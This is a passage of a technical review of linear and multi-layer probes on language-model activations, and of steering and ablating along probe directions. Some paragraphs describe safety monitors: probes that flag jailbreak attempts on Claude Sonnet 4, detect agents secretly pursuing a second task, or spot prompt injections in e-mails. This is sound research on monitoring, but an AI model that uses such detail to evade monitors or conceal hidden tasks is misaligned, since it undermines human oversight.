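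All six layers passed the exclusion rule in every final probe, and the highest loss was 0.51. Because the rule never excluded a layer, the results don't show whether it works. The six layers also don't include the earliest ones.

The rule is reasonable for their data. They trained on 152,980 examples, and a linear probe on one layer had at most 8,193 parameters. With that many examples per parameter, fitting random labels would lower the training loss only slightly, to about 0.67 or 0.68, so a layer without signal would not pass. The rule fails with less data, because a probe can memorise its examples. Below roughly six examples per input, an unpenalised linear probe gets its training loss under 0.6 even on random labels, and below about two it can usually bring the loss close to zero. With 900 examples and 4,096 inputs, every layer would pass, whether or not it had signal.

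Uneven classes cause another problem, because when one class makes up less than about 29% of the data, a probe that always predicts the base rate already has a loss below 0.6. If 10% of the examples are positive, that loss is 0.33. A safer version of the rule would compare validation loss with the loss from predicting the base rate.

Even then, the rule would exclude layers that help only in combination with other layers. This doesn't hurt score averaging, because separate probes can't use such layers.

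### Results in favour of many layers

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report the most consistent advantage for concatenation. They trained a probe to predict whether a model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search function, to complete a task. For each model, they labelled a task as needing a tool if the model answered incorrectly without one. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model began to reply. They trained it on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others from the same 15 types, which included arithmetic, looking up facts and tracing code.

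The table gives AUROC for three probes with Sun and colleagues' usual L2 penalty, λ = 10,000, and for an all-layer probe with a much weaker penalty. The embeddings count as a layer.

| Model | Inputs to all-layer probe | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59,392 | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94,720 | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.936 |
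| Qwen3 14B | 209,920 | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3 32B | 332,800 | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.935 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 135,168 | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 663,552 | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.915 |

In every model, the all-layer probe beat the better of the two single layers by 0.024 to 0.033 AUROC. With 2,250 test tasks, an AUROC near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.006, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison doesn't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that information about whether a tool is needed is distributed across the network. They tested only two single layers per model, and neither was consistently better. A third layer might have matched the all-layer probe, and only a sweep across layers could rule that out.

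The experiment does show that an all-layer probe can work with little data. When the training set for Qwen3 4B was cut from 900 tasks to 90, the probe's AUROC was still 0.894, although it had over 1,000 inputs per training example. A mean-difference probe with that ratio would have an AUROC of about 0.57 in the earlier worked example, where one layer is informative and the rest are independent noise. Real activations are evidently much easier to probe. Many layers may carry the signal, and the noise may be concentrated in a few directions instead of spread evenly over all the inputs.

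Cunningham and colleagues found an advantage to reading all layers in a different setting. They trained a concatenation probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about weapons. During training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token wouldn't decide the result, and they used a loss that gave most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get around the model's safeguards. None of these people's exchanges had been used in training. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks, and probes that read fewer layers consistently missed more.

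The share of positives missed at a low false-positive rate can reveal gains that barely change AUROC. Suppose the scores for each class are Gaussian with equal variance, and adding layers raises the distance between the class means from 4 to 4.5 standard deviations. AUROC rises only from 0.998 to 0.999, but the share of positives missed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% falls from 18% to 8%. A deployed monitor needs a very low false-positive rate, so an improvement that looks negligible in AUROC can matter a lot.

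Running a probe on extra layers takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The main reason to leave out layers is therefore to get a better probe, although storing every layer's activations for training also takes considerable space.

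In two other comparisons, more elaborate multi-layer designs did better, but neither comparison isolates the effect of layers. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested three such designs on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, using F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On Llama 3.2 3B, the design that gives all layers and tokens a fixed role in the pooling scored 73.5, the gate 80.5 and attention 84.5. The three designs ranked in the same order on two larger models. But each design combines tokens the same way it combines layers, so the gain could have come from either.

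*Telling FIBS* has a similar complication. One of its tests uses probes to detect AI agents that secretly pursue a second task. On Kimi K3, averaging six linear probes gave an AUROC of 0.89, and averaging six small neural networks gave 0.94. The axial probe reached 0.98, as did a probe that joins the six layers at each token and summarises how the result varies across tokens. In the other large models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of one another. The two averaging designs read only one token, while the other two read the whole final exchange. All four read the same six layers, so the differences come from how the probes combine layers and tokens, not from how many layers they read.

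### Mixed and negative results

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, compared concatenation with a single layer fixed in advance at a relative depth of 0.8. They used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the safety tests, the probe read a model's activations, averaged over its reply, and predicted whether another model would label the exchange unsafe. They used 1,000 prompts each from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and trained on 600 of them. The table gives the average AUROC for linear probes and for small neural networks with 64 hidden units.

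| Probe | Dataset | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.961 |
| Linear | Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Neural network | BeaverTails | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Neural network | Toxic-chat | 0.835 | 0.729 |

The extra layers made almost no difference to linear probes, but they made neural network probes perform much worse on both datasets. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger input may need different regularisation, but they did not isolate the cause.

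The number of weights is an obvious possible cause. On Llama 3.1 8B, the network's first stage has about 262,000 weights with one layer as input and 8.4 million with all 32. Also, few of the replies to the 600 training prompts were unsafe. In BeaverTails, the share was between 2% and 12%, depending on the model, or about 12 to 73 training examples.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Bakker and Louizos mainly studied probes that one can move from one model to another. To make the inputs comparable, they replaced the joined activations g(x) of a text x with its angles to several hundred reference texts a_1, a_2 and so on:

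r_k = arccos( g(x)·g(a_k) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_k)‖) )

Using angles is another way to combine layers. The product g(x)·g(a_k) is the sum of the products at each layer, so every layer affects every angle, even a layer without signal, and layers with longer activations have more influence. But the probe now has only 600 inputs. With them, the same kind of neural network scored 0.922 on BeaverTails and 0.831 on Toxic-chat, almost as high as with one layer. The information still came from all the layers, so the mere presence of the other layers can't explain why the earlier probe did badly. The large number of inputs is the more likely reason, although turning activations into angles changes more than the number of inputs.

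Bakker and Louizos also tested whether a probe could predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question before the model gave its own. On six sets of questions, the all-layer probe was again close to the single-layer probe. They tried three penalties, and which probe scored higher depended on the penalty. With the weakest, the all-layer probe scored lower on four of the six sets and tied on one. With the strongest, it scored higher on all six, by 0.001 to 0.008. On a four-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the all-layer probe's AUROC rose from 0.843 to 0.858 as the penalty grew stronger, compared with 0.855 for the single layer. Most of these differences are no larger than the standard errors.

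In their study of hidden instructions in e-mails and web pages, Dong and colleagues joined each of four layers with its neighbours, so that the probe read only three adjacent layers. On settings with new instructions, tasks and attacks, the mean AUROC of linear probes fell from 0.964 to 0.956 and the worst result fell from 0.948 to 0.921, while the best barely changed. For a neural network with a shortcut connection, the mean rose from 0.897 to 0.909 and the worst result from 0.810 to 0.888, but it still did worse than the linear probe.

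Adjacent layers are the least promising to join because they share most of their signal and noise. Joining them gives the probe little new information but lets it use the small differences between layers to fit the training settings more closely. Testing adjacent layers therefore provides little evidence about joining layers from different parts of the network.

### What explains the disagreement

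The choice of single layer probably explains much of the difference between these results. Sun and colleagues compared all layers with the middle and last layers, and Wu and Wei's sweep showed that the last layer is often a poor choice. Bakker and Louizos compared all layers with a single layer at a depth that their own sweeps supported, and found no clear advantage for using all of them. They note that, on the multiple-choice questions, concatenating layers helped mainly in comparison with shallow layers. Much of an all-layer probe's apparent advantage may therefore come from including a good layer that the single-layer comparison left out.

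Using all layers can help when the researcher doesn't know which layer is good. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between models, they also used validation data to choose the depth of a probe based on a single layer's angles. This probe tied with the all-layer version on BeaverTails, at 0.864, and scored lower on Toxic-chat, at 0.820 against 0.836. Some single layer would have done better on the test data, but selecting on validation data did not reliably find it. Comparing the all-layer probe with the best layer in hindsight would have unfairly favored the single layer, because choosing a layer by its test score makes that score too optimistic.

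Regularisation matters about as much. When Sun and colleagues weakened the penalty on the all-layer probe from λ = 10,000 to λ = 1, its AUROC fell by between 0.010 and 0.031, and its lead over the better single layer shrank to between 0 and 0.020. Bakker and Louizos used far weaker penalties. In the same units, their strongest penalty on the multiple-choice questions was λ = 100, and scores were still rising as the penalty grew. In the safety tests, they used λ = 10 for the all-layer probe. In Sun and colleagues' data, going from λ = 10 to λ = 10,000 raised the all-layer probe's AUROC by between 0.006 and 0.021. A similar gain would have turned Bakker and Louizos's ties into small wins for concatenation, unless better tuning had helped the single-layer probes as much.

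Sun and colleagues' comparison may instead have favored the all-layer probe. They describe λ = 10,000 as the default throughout their paper. If they also used it for the single-layer probes, the penalty may have been too strong for those probes. An all-layer probe can divide its weight among similar layers, which gives it a smaller penalty for the same score. If the 37 layers of Qwen3 4B were exact copies, a single-layer probe with λ = 10,000 would behave like an all-layer probe with λ = 370,000. At λ = 100,000, the all-layer probe's AUROC had already fallen from its peak of 0.949 to 0.935. Part of its 0.032 advantage in that model could therefore come from the penalty, and a fair comparison would tune λ separately for each probe.

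The training procedure can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty. Dong and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that changes every weight by roughly the same amount per step, regardless of how many there are, so with three nearly identical layers the score changes about three times as fast. When they tripled the learning rate for single-layer probes on Qwen3 8B, mean AUROC on new settings fell from 0.969 to 0.965. Faster training might account for around half of the 0.008 that the joined layers lost, though the two experiments cover different sets of layers. Longer training also lowered AUROC on Kimi K3, where the best layer's score on new settings fell from 0.974 after one pass through the training data to 0.953 after ten.

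The amount of data doesn't by itself explain why the studies disagree. According to the accuracy formula, extra layers should do the most harm when examples are scarce. But concatenating layers beat using a single layer with 900 examples in the tool study, matched it with 600 in the safety tests, and did slightly worse in the prompt-injection study, whose training sets had tens of thousands. The prompt-injection examples came from only 8 settings, and many were successive steps of the same task, so a probe can learn less from them about new settings than their number suggests. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe gained from every layer, found that more training data didn't improve it further. If the probe already had enough data, having to estimate extra weights probably did it little harm.

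The amount of training data matters much more when the probe has a large capacity. On the same 600 prompts, adding layers did not hurt the linear probe but lowered the neural network's score by 0.078 and 0.106. The axial probe has between 6.8 and 8.4 million parameters, about as many as that neural network on Llama 3.1 8B, and did well after training on over 150,000 examples. It also compresses every layer to 256 numbers with the same matrix before combining them, which limits what it can fit. Meyoyan and Del Corro's attention probe, which has 35 million parameters, was trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 89,000 examples. It kept its lead when tested on a different dataset, ToxicChat, scoring 72.9, compared with 64.8 for the gate and 53.3 for fixed pooling. A flexible probe can evidently benefit from many layers, but a few hundred examples are too few for one that gives every input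 its own set of weights.

Neither one-layer nor many-layer probes are consistently better under distribution shift. Joining layers hurt performance slightly on Dong and colleagues' new settings and improved it on the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues collected from new people. Bakker and Louizos's angle-based probes allow a closer comparison, because the one-layer and all-layer versions have the same number of inputs. Using all layers made almost no difference when they trained the probes on one safety dataset and tested them on the other. From BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, both versions had an AUROC of 0.702. In the opposite direction, the all-layer version had 0.855 and the one-layer version 0.856.

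None of these experiments identified a layer without signal and then measured the effect of adding it to a probe. A researcher could create such a layer by shuffling a real layer's activations among the examples, separately within the training and test sets. The shuffled layer would keep its scale and the correlations among its coordinates but lose any connection with the labels. Adding 1, 8 or 24 shuffled layers to an informative one, and tuning the penalty each time, would show how much of the harm in the worked examples occurs with real activations. The test would probably overstate the harm from a model's own uninformative layers, because those layers share noise with the informative ones that a probe can sometimes subtract, and shuffling destroys that relationship.

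## What steering with a probe direction shows

A probe can read a concept from activations that have no effect on the model's next word, as with most of the toxicity signal in Gemma 2 2B. Steering tests whether adding the probe's direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour. A probe used this way is a steering-style probe. Researchers often take the direction and the layer from the probe that reads the concept best, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that neither choice is reliable.

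### The intervention and its controls

A common form of the intervention is

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where h is a token's activation at the chosen layer, v is a direction of length 1 and α is the strength. With α = 0.12, the push is 12% as long as the activation. The factor ‖h‖ is there because activations grow with depth, so a push of fixed length would be large in early layers and tiny in late ones.

For a linear probe, steering along v = w/‖w‖ raises the probe's own score by α‖h‖‖w‖. This increase follows from the formula for any linear probe, even one trained on random labels, so a higher score at the steered layer is not evidence of anything. The test has to measure what the model writes or predicts.

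A stronger push changes more than the target concept. If a researcher compares two directions at the same α, the one that disturbs the model more may look better for that reason alone. Sadeghi and Becker avoid this by comparing directions at an equal side effect, which they measure on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

K = average over the sentences of Σ_t p(t) ln( p(t) / p′(t) )

Here p(t) and p′(t) are the probabilities of t as the next token without and with the push. K is zero if the push changes nothing, and for small pushes it grows with the square of the strength. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated its effect at a value of K fixed for each model and concept, between 0.0013 and 0.0028. This step is needed even with the factor ‖h‖, because α = 0.1 had a side effect roughly 100 times as large in Gemma 3 12B as in the other two models. They therefore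 used strengths ten times smaller for Gemma 3 12B.

Steering with a random direction shows how much effect any push would have. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on trivia questions. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same K raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so almost a third of the effect in the second model did not depend on the direction.

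A random direction matched only in length is a more lenient control. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found that mean-difference directions affected the output 90% more than random directions of the same length. A concept direction could therefore beat this control just because the model is more sensitive to it than to a random direction.

Researchers also need to check fluency, because a model that only repeats "happy" would get a high score for happiness. Shafran and Geva score the concept (c) and fluency (f) separately and take the harmonic mean, 2cf/(c + f), which is zero if either score is zero.

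### What a successful push proves

If the behaviour appears and the controls don't produce it, then steering along v at that layer and strength is enough to change the behaviour. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on v.

Steering can push activations far outside their usual range. Suppose activations have length 100, and joyful and neutral texts differ by 2 along v. At α = 0.12 the push has length 12, six times the natural difference. Later layers might respond to a push that large but not to a difference of 2. A steering result is more informative if a push no longer than the gap between the classes is enough to produce it.

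Another reason is that many directions can have the same effect. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular directions that each induced the same behaviour. The model is unlikely to use all of them normally. Ablating a particular direction tests whether the model needs it.

Steering that fails to change the model's behaviour is just as ambiguous. The steering strength may be too low, later layers may cancel the change, or the prompt may give the model no opportunity to show the behaviour.

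### Why the best classifier can steer badly

For a small push, the change in any output measure is α‖h‖ g·v, where g is the gradient, the rate at which the measure rises with each coordinate of the activation. The gradient depends on what later layers compute, while a probe's weights depend on how activations are distributed in the training texts, so the two need not point in the same direction.

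A two-dimensional example shows how far apart they can be. Let the concept c be +1 or −1, and let the activation be

h = (c + 2s + e, s)

where s is noise with standard deviation 1 that both coordinates share, and e is further noise with standard deviation 0.5. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so the mean difference is Δμ = (2, 0). The best classifier subtracts twice the second coordinate from the first, which removes s completely, so its direction is (1, −2). The family (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, introduced earlier, gives the direction (1 + λ, −2) and connects the two:

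| λ | Direction | AUROC as a probe | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −2) | 0.998 | 0.45 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose later layers respond only to the first coordinate. A push of length 1 along the mean difference then has its full effect, while a push of the same length along the best classifier's direction has 45% of that effect. The rest of the push goes into the second coordinate, which the probe uses only to correct for noise. Using that coordinate makes the probe more accurate but weakens steering along its direction.

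If later layers also computed the first coordinate minus twice the second, the example's result would reverse, and the classifier's direction would steer 2.2 times as strongly as the mean difference. Experiments are needed to determine which case is closer to a real model.

Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering changed the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they prompted the model with the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words.

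Probing worked best when λ was about equal to the average within-class variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth, with ten depths tested for each model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where steering with the mean difference had almost no effect.

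How much steering effect a probe direction loses relative to the mean difference depends on the concept. With λ equal to the average variance, the truthfulness direction had 21%, 25% and 64% of the mean difference's effect at the same K. The sentiment direction had 76% to 100%, and intermediate directions steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But the texts used for the sentiment probes were longer than the steering prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the sentiment direction had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in two of the three models.

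They could predict much of this from geometry. The directions at the probe end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and within the side-effect budget they could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference. If only the component along the mean difference changes the behaviour, the product of these two numbers is the effect relative to steering with the mean difference. Over the 14 directions, the predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The first case in the two-dimensional example therefore seems closer to reality, at least for these concepts. The result covers directions computed from this formula, but a trained logistic probe may point in a different direction.

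### Restricting a probe to directions that matter

Shafran and Geva looked for the source of the problem in the model's own sensitivity. They measure a concept by the total probability q of a set of words that express it. For a small push, the change in q is proportional to a product of three factors:

- Capacity is how much the push changes the scores of likely next tokens at all.
- Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), so it is largest when the concept's words are neither very unlikely nor already certain.
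- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in token scores and membership in the set of concept words.

Responsiveness depends on the total probability of the concept's words, not on the direction. It is 0.5 when that probability is one half and about 0.01 when it is 1 in 10,000, so the same push would have about one-fiftieth of the effect in the second case. In tests on ordinary web text, low responsiveness reduced the effect of steering by 95% and low capacity reduced it by 84%, while low alignment could make the push suppress the concept. A researcher who steers towards joy on a prompt about tax law may therefore see no effect, even with a good direction.

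Capacity varies greatly between directions. For a direction v, it equals √(vᵀGv), where the matrix G combines how sensitive each token's score is to each coordinate, weighted by the token's probability. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, nearly all the sensitivity was in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of about 4,000. Ordinary linear probes had roughly a fifth less capacity than mean differences.

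Shafran and Geva call their remedy a causal probe. They average G over the training texts, keep the 128 directions with the greatest capacity, and train a linear probe that uses only those directions. After every training step, they project the weights back onto the subspace those directions span. Across 50 concepts, the median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

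The causal probes often steered about as well as the mean difference, so someone who only wants to steer gains little from the extra work. The probes' advantage is that a single direction can both detect a concept and steer it. Excluding directions that make up about 97% of the space lowered accuracy on these concepts only slightly, yet an unrestricted probe put enough weight on those directions to weaken its steering considerably.

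### Whether the best layer for reading is the best for steering

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested the choice of layer on three models that accept text, audio and images. At each layer they computed the mean difference between emotional and neutral examples, then removed from it the two directions in which the whole dataset varied most. They added the result to the activations while the model continued neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated how joyful, angry or sad the replies were. Because they steered only with mean differences, the experiment does not test the use of probe weights as a direction.

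Their main result is a 26-fold gap in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The table shows the change in the probability of joy, averaged over 30 prompts, with α = 0.12 at every steered layer.

| Steered layers | Change | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
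| 27 (best for probing) | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The ratio of 26 is 0.549, the result with four pushes, divided by 0.021, the result with one. Four pushes can add up to four times as much to the residual stream as one, and the comparison doesn't hold the side effect fixed. The 0.021 is also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ratio would be about 4 if the denominator were at the upper end of its interval, and infinite if it were zero.

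Comparing layer 18 with layer 27 is fairer, because both involve a single push. The effect is 7.2 times as large at layer 18, but the interval for layer 18 also just includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the position of the push matters more than the number of layers. That is true of the ratios, since going from one layer to four multiplies the effect by only 3.6. In absolute terms, however, the number of layers matters more. Moving the push from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.131 to the probability of joy, and the three extra layers add another 0.397.

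A larger sweep makes the difference between the two layers more credible. With 20 prompts and five random seeds per layer, steering at layer 18 raised joy by 0.194, the most of any single layer, while steering at the last three had almost no effect. Steering probably works better at layer 18 than at layer 27, but how much better is unknown.

Layer 27 is also a special case because it is the last layer. Only the final normalisation and the output step follow it, so steering there can change the next-token scores directly, but there is no later layer to process the change.

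The other two models had their best layers elsewhere. In the table, a depth of 1.00 is the last layer, and the last column is the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering effect.

| Model | Best depth for probing | Best depth for steering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

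In the three models Wang and colleagues tested, the best layers for probing and steering were 7, 10 and 9 layers apart. They had decided in advance to count a gap of at least five layers, or a correlation below 0.30, as a dissociation. All three models met the first criterion, but no correlation fell below 0.30, so probe accuracy did carry some information about where steering would work.

The gap in Qwen may be partly noise. Qwen's probing curve shows how accurately probes trained on audio or images recognised five emotions in 125 texts. Accuracy peaked at about 56%. At layer 20, the best layer for steering, it had reached 95% of that peak, which is about 3 percentage points below it. An accuracy measured on 125 texts has a standard error of about 4 points. The comparison between layers is somewhat more precise than that because they share some errors, but a rule that took the earliest layer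 within one standard error of the best could well have chosen layer 20.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that steering works best in a narrow band between 0.48 and 0.74 of the depth, whatever the architecture. Three models are too few to establish this, since three depths drawn at random would lie within a band that narrow about 17% of the time. MiniCPM is a particularly weak data point, because steering it at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 changed joy by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero. Its best layer for steering, 19, may be the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

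Their explanation relies on the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer as if the network ended there. In Qwen, the emotion's name typically entered the 50 highest-ranked tokens at layer 23. They suggest that steering works best shortly before this, when the concept is already present but the model hasn't settled on a word. They turned the idea into a formula, in which the steering effect is proportional to

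(probe accuracy − θ) × (number of remaining layers − m)

with negative factors set to zero. They fitted θ and m separately for each model. The formula put the steering peak at layer 20 in Qwen, where it was, and at layer 16 in Phi-4, one layer too late. In MiniCPM it predicted layer 10, nine layers too early. Two free constants per model make it easy to place a single peak correctly, so the failure is more informative than the two successes.

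### A second sweep with other concepts

Sadeghi and Becker measured probing and mean-difference steering at the same ten depths, so their sweep is a useful check on the band. The last column below shows how much of the strongest steering effect a researcher would get by choosing the layer with the highest probe AUROC.

| Model and concept | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Effect kept |
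|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, truthfulness | 14 of 32 | 10 | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, truthfulness | 16 of 32 | 14 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B, truthfulness | 24 of 48 | 21 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment | 14 of 32 | 28 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, sentiment | 18 of 32 | 28 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B, sentiment | 21 of 48 | 24 | 76% |

Only one of the six best steering layers, the one for sentiment in Gemma, falls in the band from 0.48 to 0.74. The best layers for truthfulness were somewhat earlier than that. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the best layer was at a relative depth of 0.875, the deepest tested. This may be partly because the measure covers only the next word, which steering near the output can affect directly, whereas Wang and colleagues scored whole replies.

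Choosing the layer by probe AUROC would have lost between 6% and 32% of the steering effect here, far less than the 26-fold gap suggests. This was partly luck, because AUROC was nearly flat from 3/8 of the depth onwards while the steering effect varied widely. Layers 10 and 20 of Llama were equally good for reading truthfulness, with probe AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.948, but steering with the mean difference was seven times as strong at layer 10.

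The figures compare layers at the same relative push (α = 0.1 or 0.01) rather than the same K, because each layer had its own budget. Some of the variation between layers could therefore reflect how much the push disturbed the model overall.

### Pushes that fade

Steering can also fail because its effect doesn't last. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy or sad the story was from 0 to 10. Linear probes on the story's activations predicted these ratings well, but adding the happiness probe's weights at a single layer didn't change them.

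To find out why, they read the steered activations with probes on later layers. The effect on happiness disappeared within a few layers. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output and the ratings changed.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to later layers correcting the intervention. That is possible, but the score could also drop while the push is still present. A later probe with weights w′ registers the push only in proportion to w′·v, and probes on different layers can rely on quite different directions even if they agree about ordinary text. Measuring the component of the later activations along v would distinguish the two explanations.

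Steering at eight layers adds more of the probe direction in total than steering at one layer with the same strength. Matching the totals, by using eight times the strength at the one layer or one eighth of the strength at each of the eight, would show whether spreading the steering across layers matters.

In the same study, steering with the mean difference worked at a single layer, which fits with the probe weights being the weaker choice of direction. But the mean difference had a smaller maximum effect on the intended emotion than the probe weights did when the researchers steered at several layers, and it changed other emotions less. These results come from one model and one kind of text, and the fading appears only in plots.

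### Steering where the answer can't be read

Nadaf found cases in which steering succeeded even though the logit lens didn't reveal the correct answer at any layer of the unsteered model. The experiment steered with function vectors, which are mean differences between prompts that contain worked examples of a task and prompts that don't. For example, adding the vector for "country to capital" can make a model name the capital without any examples. Nadaf tested 12 such tasks on six models.

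The threshold for success was low for both methods. Steering counted as a success if the model was right more than 10% of the time, and the logit lens if the answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens more than 10% of the time at the best layer.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. Nadaf expected the opposite pattern, in which a model holds the answer but steering fails to produce it, and found only three such cases.

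The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix instead of a trained probe, so it can find an answer only if the activation already points towards the answer's token, whereas a linear probe can use any direction. Nadaf also trained small neural-network probes, with shuffled labels as a control, and the probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

Another difference is that the vector appears to carry an instruction such as "name the capital", while the lens tests for the answer, "Paris". At layer 4 the model may have the instruction but not yet have computed the answer. That would explain why function vectors usually worked best early in the network, while the answers became readable only towards the end. The ten cases therefore don't show that a model can be steered along a concept that no linear probe could read. A probe trained to tell prompts with examples from prompts without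 them might well succeed at layer 4.

Steering experiments show that the right layer for steering depends on what the direction represents. An instruction needs many later layers to take effect, while a push towards positive words can work close to the output.

### Choosing a layer for steering

Probe accuracy can rule out layers for steering. If the two classes have the same average activation at a layer, there is no mean difference to add. The researcher has to steer at the remaining layers to find out which one works.

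A reasonable test would steer at five or six depths spread across the whole network, try several strengths at each, and compare the effects at equal K and acceptable fluency. The mean difference is a better direction to start with than the probe weights, which can be tested alongside it. Steering at several layers at once should be a separate option with its own strength, so that it doesn't look better just because it adds a larger total push.

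The layer with the strongest effect then needs a fresh test, because selecting the highest result inflates its measured effect, just as it inflates the best probe's score. Shafran and Geva apply this principle to steering strength, which they choose by cross-validation over prompts. Comparing layers also takes more prompts than usual. With 30 prompts, the joy effect at layer 18 had a standard error of about 0.08. Distinguishing two layers whose effects differ by 0.05 would take around 600 prompts per layer if their errors were independent, and fewer if they share the same prompts.

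## What ablating a probe direction shows

A probe whose direction a researcher ablates, instead of adding it to the activations, is an ablation-style probe. With ŵ = w/‖w‖ as the probe's direction at length 1, the usual ablation replaces each activation h at a layer with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and lets the later layers continue from h′. The product h·ŵ is the activation's component along the direction, so the formula subtracts that component and leaves the rest alone. Afterwards the probe's score is w·h′ + b = b for every text, and the probe can't tell any two texts apart.

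If a model fails at a task after researchers ablate a probe's direction, they usually conclude that the model needed the concept. If its behaviour doesn't change, they usually conclude that it didn't use the concept, however accurately the probe could read it. Both conclusions assume that the concept is gone from the layer, but ablating the direction only guarantees that this particular probe can no longer read it.

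### Two copies of one concept

*Refit the Probe*, a June 2026 paper by Yuhang Jiang, gives a small counterexample. Suppose a layer stores a label y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablation gives h′ = (0, y). The original probe can no longer recover y, but a new probe trained on h′ reads it from the second coordinate without error. The behaviour collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate and does not change if they use the second, although the layer still contains y in both cases.

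The example only works if the probe ignores one copy. A probe with L2 regularisation would weight exact copies equally, and ablating its direction would remove both. But if the copies differ slightly, a new probe can still recover the label after the ablation. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, and the two copies of it have independent noise with variances of 0.01 and 0.04. The best linear classifier weights them 4 to 1. Ablating that direction leaves the component along (1, −4), from which a new probe still classifies more than 99.9% of examples correctly.

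*LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower error than a constant guess if and only if the classes have different average activations. This holds for logistic regression's error and any other convex error. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average activation. With a convex error, replacing each text's score with its class's average score never increases the total error. If the classes have the same average activation, this replacement gives every text the same score, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

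An ablation thus has to remove the mean difference Δμ, not the probe's weights. Removing ŵ leaves a difference between the class averages of length

‖Δμ‖ × √(1 − c²)

where c is the cosine between ŵ and Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker's best-reading directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. Ablating such a direction would leave 89% to 97% of the difference between the classes in place.

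*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover AUROC. Suppose every positive example scores 0, while 90% of the negatives score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes average 0, but reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.9.

### What refitted probes recover

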